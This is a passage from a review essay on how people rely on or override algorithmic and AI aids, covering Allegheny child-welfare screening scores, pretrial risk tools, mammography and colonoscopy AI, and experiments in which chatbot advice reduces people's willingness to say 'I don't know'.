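The county must investigate reports of child abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). It can dismiss other reports, which mostly concern neglect or a risk of harm. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps call screeners decide which of these to investigate.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's first version, which used two statistical models built from reports the county received between 2010 and 2014. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. The inputs came from county records on everyone connected with the report, including past welfare cases, criminal history, public benefits and behavioural health.

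The program converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering about a twentieth of the children. The screener saw only the highest score that any child in the family got from either model. If three children scored 6, 9 and 14 for removal and 8, 11 and 16 for a new report, the screen showed 16. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the program labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. About 15% of children would score that high, but the share of families with a mandatory screen-in would be larger because one high-scoring child is enough to trigger the label.

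Both outcomes are proxies for harm, because they record what adults did about a child. A neighbour's second call counts as a new report whether or not anything is wrong, and a child whose suffering nobody notices counts as safe. Removal also usually follows an investigation, so screeners' past decisions affected the data.

The score did not include what the caller had just said. Screeners heard the call and could also look up the family's records, but each case had hundreds of items, and few people could read them all. That was the county's main reason for wanting a score.

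### When the scores were wrong

The fault came from database queries that fed the models. Some wrongly returned zero, so the program might treat a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and found that most of those shown on screen had been right or nearly right, but some were far off.

They analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate, those about families already under investigation, and those without a score. They first checked whether staff used the score at all, since people who ignore a score can't be misled by it. Before the launch, screeners investigated 58% of the reports that would have received the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the reports that received it. The tool changed which families were investigated, but the share of all reports investigated stayed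 at about 45%.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, all others | about 30% |

Staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with the mandatory label, but they still dismissed a third of these reports, and a larger share of those labeled by mistake. Among reports that should have had the label, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, including cases where the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low.

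Staff did less well with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated those families about as often as families correctly given the same score. This is the reverse of Skitka's crew experiment, in which training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The results may differ because a screener has a caller on the line and must make a decision whatever the score.

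A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the model's corrected output, which might itself be a poor guide to the child's safety. The findings of social workers who visited the families are a better test. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers worked for the same system, but they had seen the home. Some mismatches arose because records changed after the call, for example when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator, so a few "correct" scores may reflect later discoveries. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this had little effect.

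### Why the staff did not follow them

The screeners may not have noticed the fault. They saw only the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs behind it might have exposed the error. A screener who listened to the caller, read the file and treated the score as one more piece of evidence would have produced much the same results. This practice is arguably more reassuring than an ability to spot errors, because it works even when nobody suspects an error.

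De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the results mainly to that other information. The records system still held the correct values, and staff had time to read them. Staff had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. Newer staff may lack this experience, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who have always had a score would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about people who run automated plants.

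They also suggest that the lack of an explanation may have helped. If the tool had summarised the reasons for each score, staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file.

Child-welfare workers elsewhere seem to treat scores in a similar way. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually kept their view because they thought the algorithm put too much weight on a family's past and lacked context. They did not object in principle to using an algorithm.

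But people also say "it doesn't know the context" when they override a formula for no good reason. The Allegheny study shows that staff resisted miscalculated scores, but it doesn't show that overriding correct scores made children safer.

### Judges who overrule a score

Researchers have tested overrides of working algorithms in American courts, where judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see a risk score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges rejected 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

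Judging an override requires knowing what the defendant would have done if released, which nobody can observe for people in jail. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They estimated what the strict judges' detainees would have done from the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released. They then compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants, starting from the lowest scores. They held the share constant because a lenient judge would otherwise have looked inaccurate merely for releasing more people.

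Defendants missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often when judges decided than under the rule. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done no worse by overriding the algorithm at random.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they used different information from outside the score. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In Meehl's terms, these overrides lacked real "broken legs", facts outside the score that justify departing from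 it. The judges also had little time to find such facts, since they usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. In about half of 1,891 cases, the judge received a recommendation for or against cash bail, a sum that the defendant must deposit to be released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it, so it had some influence. It did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following it in every case would have been less accurate than letting the judge decide alone, at least for predicting violent crime.

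The two studies measured different things. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, but only 5% of cases led to a new violent offence, so most of those recommendations must have been unnecessary if judged by violent crime alone, however well the formula ranked defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which removed that kind of harshness from their comparison. A judge who ranks defendants less accurately than a formula can therefore still make better decisions if the formula's recommendations are too strict.

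What counts as too strict depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed offence. For failure to appear in court, an unnecessary cash bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed case.

### Overrides with another aim

People sometimes override a risk score for reasons other than their own prediction. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation with those just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, so judges did take the scores into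 account. But neither reoffending nor the total number of people locked up clearly fell.

Part of the reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so it raises the risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants. If judges had followed the scores fully, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young defendants' sentences.

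An override rate doesn't show whether people distrusted a prediction or disagreed about what to do with it. The judges' leniency looks like under-reliance when measured by reoffending alone, but they may have believed the score and still thought that a 19-year-old deserved another chance. Likewise, the Allegheny screeners could trust a high score and still dismiss a report because an investigation had just ended.

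People also sometimes follow a recommendation without being persuaded by it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She thinks a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for a decision. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who then commits a crime has worse consequences for them than detaining someone harmless, and a low score gives them some protection from blame. However, *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

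### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion come from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015). In several, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results. Others saw human forecasts, both kinds or neither. Everyone then chose whether a human's forecasts or the model's would determine their pay.

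People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more readily than in a person who made similar or larger mistakes. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far people moved:

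weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 70 kg, is advised 80 kg and settles on 75 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave the same advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants also often chose the model when they had not seen it perform. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lower it too far once they see one fail. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm was weaker when people chose between its estimate and their own, rather than another person's. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living discounted the algorithm more than lay people did, and were less accurate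 as a result.

### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

People's average trust in an algorithm can also hide differences that depend on whom it assesses. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about schoolteachers' jobs. Participants received a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, 605 participants gave the algorithm's predictions no more weight than the expert's.

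In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare-benefits affair, again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective following. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but hard to check without a comparison group of officials who hadn't heard of it.

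Their test compares trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so it would miss people who trusted both too much. The evidence from real decisions is also less reassuring than the result for civil servants. In the Virginia courts where scores had the most influence, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Each decision to follow or reject a score might have looked reasonable by itself.

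### What tips people towards too much or too little trust

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, such as working out whether an engine is on fire, where someone could in principle find the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve forecasts, where even a good model makes visible mistakes, as the attempts to predict children's grades showed. But Logg's participants leaned towards the algorithm even when making forecasts, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

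Having seen the aid fail explains more. Seeing an aid fail makes people check it, which helps if they have something better to check it against, like the gauges in Skitka's simulator. When forecasting, they usually have only their own judgment. If that is worse than the model, as it was in Dietvorst's experiments, each mistake they see the model make pushes them to rely on their own worse judgment instead.

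Other information protects people from relying on a faulty score only if their work requires them to use it, as the screeners' work did. The benefit also depends on how well they use it, as the bail judges showed. Staff who give weight to their own reading of a case will limit the damage when a score is faulty, but many of them will be less accurate when it isn't. Angelova and colleagues propose giving more freedom to people who have shown that their overrides are good. To do that, an agency must record overrides and track the outcomes, and in child welfare the outcomes are themselves proxies.

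### The tool and its critics in 2026

The county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists changes to the outcomes the tool predicts, its inputs and the policy attached to its scores. The findings on the software fault therefore describe an older system.

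Critics have focused on which families the tool singles out. A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, summarised in *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. Families who have used public services also have more records that feed into the models.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of Black children fell slightly after the launch and those of white children rose slightly, but a gap can narrow and still be large. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2022 that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with the 9-point gap produced by the screeners' actual decisions. On this measure the overrides helped, although a smaller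 gap does not by itself mean that screeners picked the right families.

The county's website still presented the tool as in use in autumn 2026. Any screener hired in the past ten years has learned the job with its score on the screen. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". In 2024 the department had described it more exactly, as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years. The shorter wording omits the judge's order, which made it clear that the score is a proxy.

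## AI readings of mammograms and colonoscopies

Mistakes are easier to check in cancer screening than in child welfare, where nobody can be sure whether a score was right because the recorded outcomes are proxies. A biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and many of the cancers that doctors miss are found within a few years. Researchers can therefore look for both the errors that an AI causes and those it prevents.

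### Twelve planted mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

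| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Experience made a bigger difference in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). False AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. Experience does not always help, though. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that the more experienced pilots in Mosier's simulator study were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

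The table shows how easily wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how much harm an AI does in a clinic. The radiologists always saw a suggestion when they graded an image, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and medical reasoning, notes that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

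The error rate matters because the overall effect of an aid is roughly:

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × gain from right advice − e × loss from wrong advice

Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 70% of the images correctly on their own (an invented figure). Right suggestions then raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 50. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, the aid lowers their overall accuracy by 8 points. If 5% are wrong, it raises their accuracy by 7 points. The two effects cancel out when about 17% are wrong.

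Even this calculation assumes that people would treat a better aid the same way. They might check it less, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts, so each wrong suggestion would do more harm. Or they might take more care with a real patient.

An AI can also mislead a doctor by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at those cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The additional misses were omission errors, probably from the weak form of automation bias. The researchers had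 again included many more AI errors than a clinic would see.

### Agreeing with an AI and being influenced by it

The pathologists described earlier, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, worked with an AI whose error rate had not been set by the researchers. Their 38 harmful switches made up about 7% of all 560 estimates. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Yet the pathologists' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

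Since harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the improvement probably came mostly from cases where the experts moved only part of the way towards the AI's estimate. For example, if the true share is 40%, the expert's first estimate is 30% and the AI's is 46%, their average, 38%, is closer than either. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, a bias towards a number one has been shown. But they also cite research suggesting that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational, so much of this anchoring may have been good practice.

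The experts made their assisted estimates at least two weeks after their unaided ones. Some of the estimates might have changed even without AI, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examined four studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions, including readings of MRI scans, X-rays and heart traces. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but high agreement may mean only that both would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a doctor and an AI initially agree on 75 of 100 cases, and the doctor then switches to the AI's answer in six others. They now agree on 81, but the AI has changed only six decisions, and some of those changes may have been for the worse.

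In the MRI study, under-reliance on the AI was a larger problem than over-reliance. The odds of a clinician wrongly keeping a first answer were about seven times the odds of rightly switching to the AI's. Training those clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have made their decisions worse.

### Doctors and faulty chatbot advice

Chatbots give doctors a diagnosis and an argument for it, rather than a mark on an image. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors could consult a chatbot while working through six written cases. For half of them, the researchers put serious errors into the chatbot's advice on three cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The course did not fully protect them, but it may have helped, which the trial could not test because it included no untrained doctors.

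In a trial with 50 doctors, the problem was instead that they failed to benefit from an aid that far outscored them. Half could use GPT-4, a chatbot model from 2023, as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when it worked on the cases alone, and newer models would probably do better still.

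Both results would make sense if doctors struggled to tell good advice from bad. Sánchez suggests that how much they struggle depends on how hard the advice is to check. A radiologist can quickly look again at a marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty for operators asked to approve a computer's decisions. No trial has tested this explanation directly. It also accounts for wrong marks better than missing ones, because when a mark is missing, the radiologist has no spot to recheck.

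The source of the advice may matter less. In another experiment in the review, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Did Polish endoscopists lose their skill?

Doctors use colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the live video. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people in which these tools raised the share of examinations where doctors found an adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. Doctors who get used to such marks might search less well without them.

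Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. Because the clinics were in a trial, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

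Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested for lasting effects of AI use. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

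| Share of examinations with a find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with the AI's help than they had earlier without it. Either a few months of using AI had made them worse at finding adenomas even with its help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation is plausible because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in comments published by Science Media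 Centre Spain (2025) that this increase in workload might explain the fall in detection.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and for more than a third of patients they did not know the reason for the examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether busier doctors had hurried. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had raised those rates. However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

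Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but started waiting for a mark to appear, as Skitka's students waited for messages from their aid. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience probably don't forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI, which is evidence against lasting deskilling, at least in doctors who use it for a limited period. But the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their decline could have been a habit that fades once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which the Polish one included if they were adenomas. And the inexperienced Norwegians were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues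 mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in performance in examinations without AI, though learning over time could have hidden a loss there too.

A trial in which the same doctors work with and without AI could overstate its benefit if using it makes their unaided work worse. In the later period of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without, so the AI seemed to help, but both rates were lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before it was introduced.

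The detection rate is only a proxy for preventing cancer. In the meta-analysis, AI raised the detection rate for advanced growths only from 11.5% to 12.7%. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a randomised trial at clinics that already found many adenomas, reports that the extra adenomas found were mostly tiny.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

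Breast screening has better evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms that the system rated as higher-risk, and one radiologist read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas.

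The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the same women.

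| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower in the AI group, which is a strong result for a health service short of radiologists, even if the AI prevented no interval cancers.

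ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduced later cancer diagnoses by 12%. The interval-cancer rate was indeed 12% lower, but the statistical range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance. The trial's purpose was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly. There were also fewer large and fast-growing interval cancers in the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues presented those counts only as a description.

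Approximate numbers of women can be calculated from the rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 265 in the other, a difference of 75. Interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93, a difference of 11. If all 75 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers than it did. Most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would have been found later, when they might have been harder to treat, or that would never have caused trouble.

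Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm, and it leads to treatment that does the patient no good. It also raises sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. In MASAI, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is somewhat reassuring because confined cancers are more often harmless. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

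In November 2026 England launched a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With that many women, researchers could estimate any effect on interval cancers much more precisely.

### How an aid can cause errors and still help

The MASAI results are consistent with the eye-tracking study. Suppose 100 of the women screened have cancer, and an AI marks 90 of the cancers and misses 10. The middle row below roughly follows the fall from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking study, and the other figures are invented.

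| | Found by a radiologist alone | Found by a radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI marks (90) | 67 | 78 |
| Cancers the AI misses (10) | 7 | 4 |
| All cancers (100) | 74 | 82 |

With the AI, the radiologist finds eight more cancers overall but misses three, in other women, that they would have found alone. Nobody can identify those three women afterwards, because their records look like those of women whose cancer the radiologist would have missed anyway. A trial like MASAI compares the figures in the bottom row, which matter most for deciding whether to use the AI. The middle row shows where the AI, or the way radiologists use it, could still be improved.

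RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch's suggestions for reducing the damage include showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for the last two is mixed at best. The doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed bad advice, and making pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier's experiment.

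### What a hospital should measure

To count separately the errors that an AI corrects and the errors it introduces, a hospital could record the doctor's reading before showing the AI's, then record the final decision and compare both with the biopsy or follow-up result. It can't work out these counts from the AI's accuracy or from how often its doctors agree with the AI. Doing this for a sample of cases is better than doing it for every patient, because the extra step takes time and may make doctors more careful than usual.

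The hospital could also switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish clinics did, and compare the results. It could then tell whether doctors still worked well unaided, if it had measured their performance before the AI arrived and tracked changes in its patients. Sánchez proposes monitoring unaided skill and how often doctors override the AI, but says both ideas still need testing. The hospital would learn little from the override rate alone, since good and bad bail judges overrode their algorithm about equally often.

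Some failures are invisible to doctors who see one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

The most important outcomes are the hardest for a single clinic to measure. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 35 interval cancers at the rate in MASAI's standard group, and would have to wait up to two years to count them all. Chance alone could easily put the count between 24 and 46. If using AI raised the expected number by 20%, that would add only seven cancers, and the clinic would need to pool its figures with those of many others to detect the increase.

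## Chatbot advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A radiologist has to grade every mammogram, but most people who don't know the answer to a question can say so. Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance count only whether a person accepts or rejects advice, so they omit this option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people admit ignorance less often when an AI's answer is available.

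### Wrong advice about films

In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. They could always decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know" or leaving the space blank. Only some could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that online text rarely mentions, so the model nearly always answered wrongly.

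In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%.

The last three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows results from the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants and included a reminder of these terms with every question. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

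| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, unpaid | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, paid | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, paid | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With the AI, unpaid participants answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that would have been correct. Yet they were more confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence from 0 to 100, unpaid participants without the AI averaged 30, close to the 28% of questions they got right. Those with the AI averaged 76 but got only 10% right.

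Paid participants consulted the AI on about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for other participants, and got more of them right. They also declined to answer more often, by 9 percentage points without the AI and 6 with it. The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no clear sign of this. In the third experiment, where they announced the terms only once, payment did not clearly change how often people declined.

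On these terms, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Over six questions, the average result in cents was:

without the AI: 60 × (0.27 − 0.32) = −3

with the AI: 60 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −36

People without the AI also guessed too often and ended up with a loss, which they could have avoided by declining every question. The loss was twelve times as large for people with the AI.

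In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside each question without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do above search results. The findings were much the same. Unpaid participants declined to answer 35% of the questions without the AI and 1% with it.

### What planted mistakes can show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what the participants could know, and they had little reason to suspect that this AI was wrong nearly every time. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. A confidence of 76 is therefore not absurd for someone used to chatbots like those.

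The experiments are mainly evidence of what people do when a chatbot is wrong and nothing reveals the mistake. They do not show how often that happens. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also do not show whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely if the AI were usually right. If people did, it would mostly be a benefit, because correct answers would be replacing "I don't know".

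In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

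In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, so right answers raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 14. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised overall accuracy to about 51%. By the formula used earlier for mammograms, it would have lowered overall accuracy only if it had been wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles, assuming people responded to its advice the same way.

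Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among the other participants. They solved 63% of the puzzles with the chatbot, which was wrong half the time, and 64% without it, so the chatbot no longer helped once people had payment and feedback.

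Shaw and Nave call the overall pattern "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while still directing the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why generative AI reduced how much students learned from maths problems when calculators and search engines had not.

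It is less clear that the people solving puzzles had stopped reasoning. In the first experiment, those who consulted the chatbot accepted about 80% of its wrong answers, but many people reach the same wrong answers on their own. The chatbot also gave a short explanation, which some may have read and found convincing. The answers alone don't show whether a person was persuaded or never thought about it. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

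### When rejecting advice takes effort

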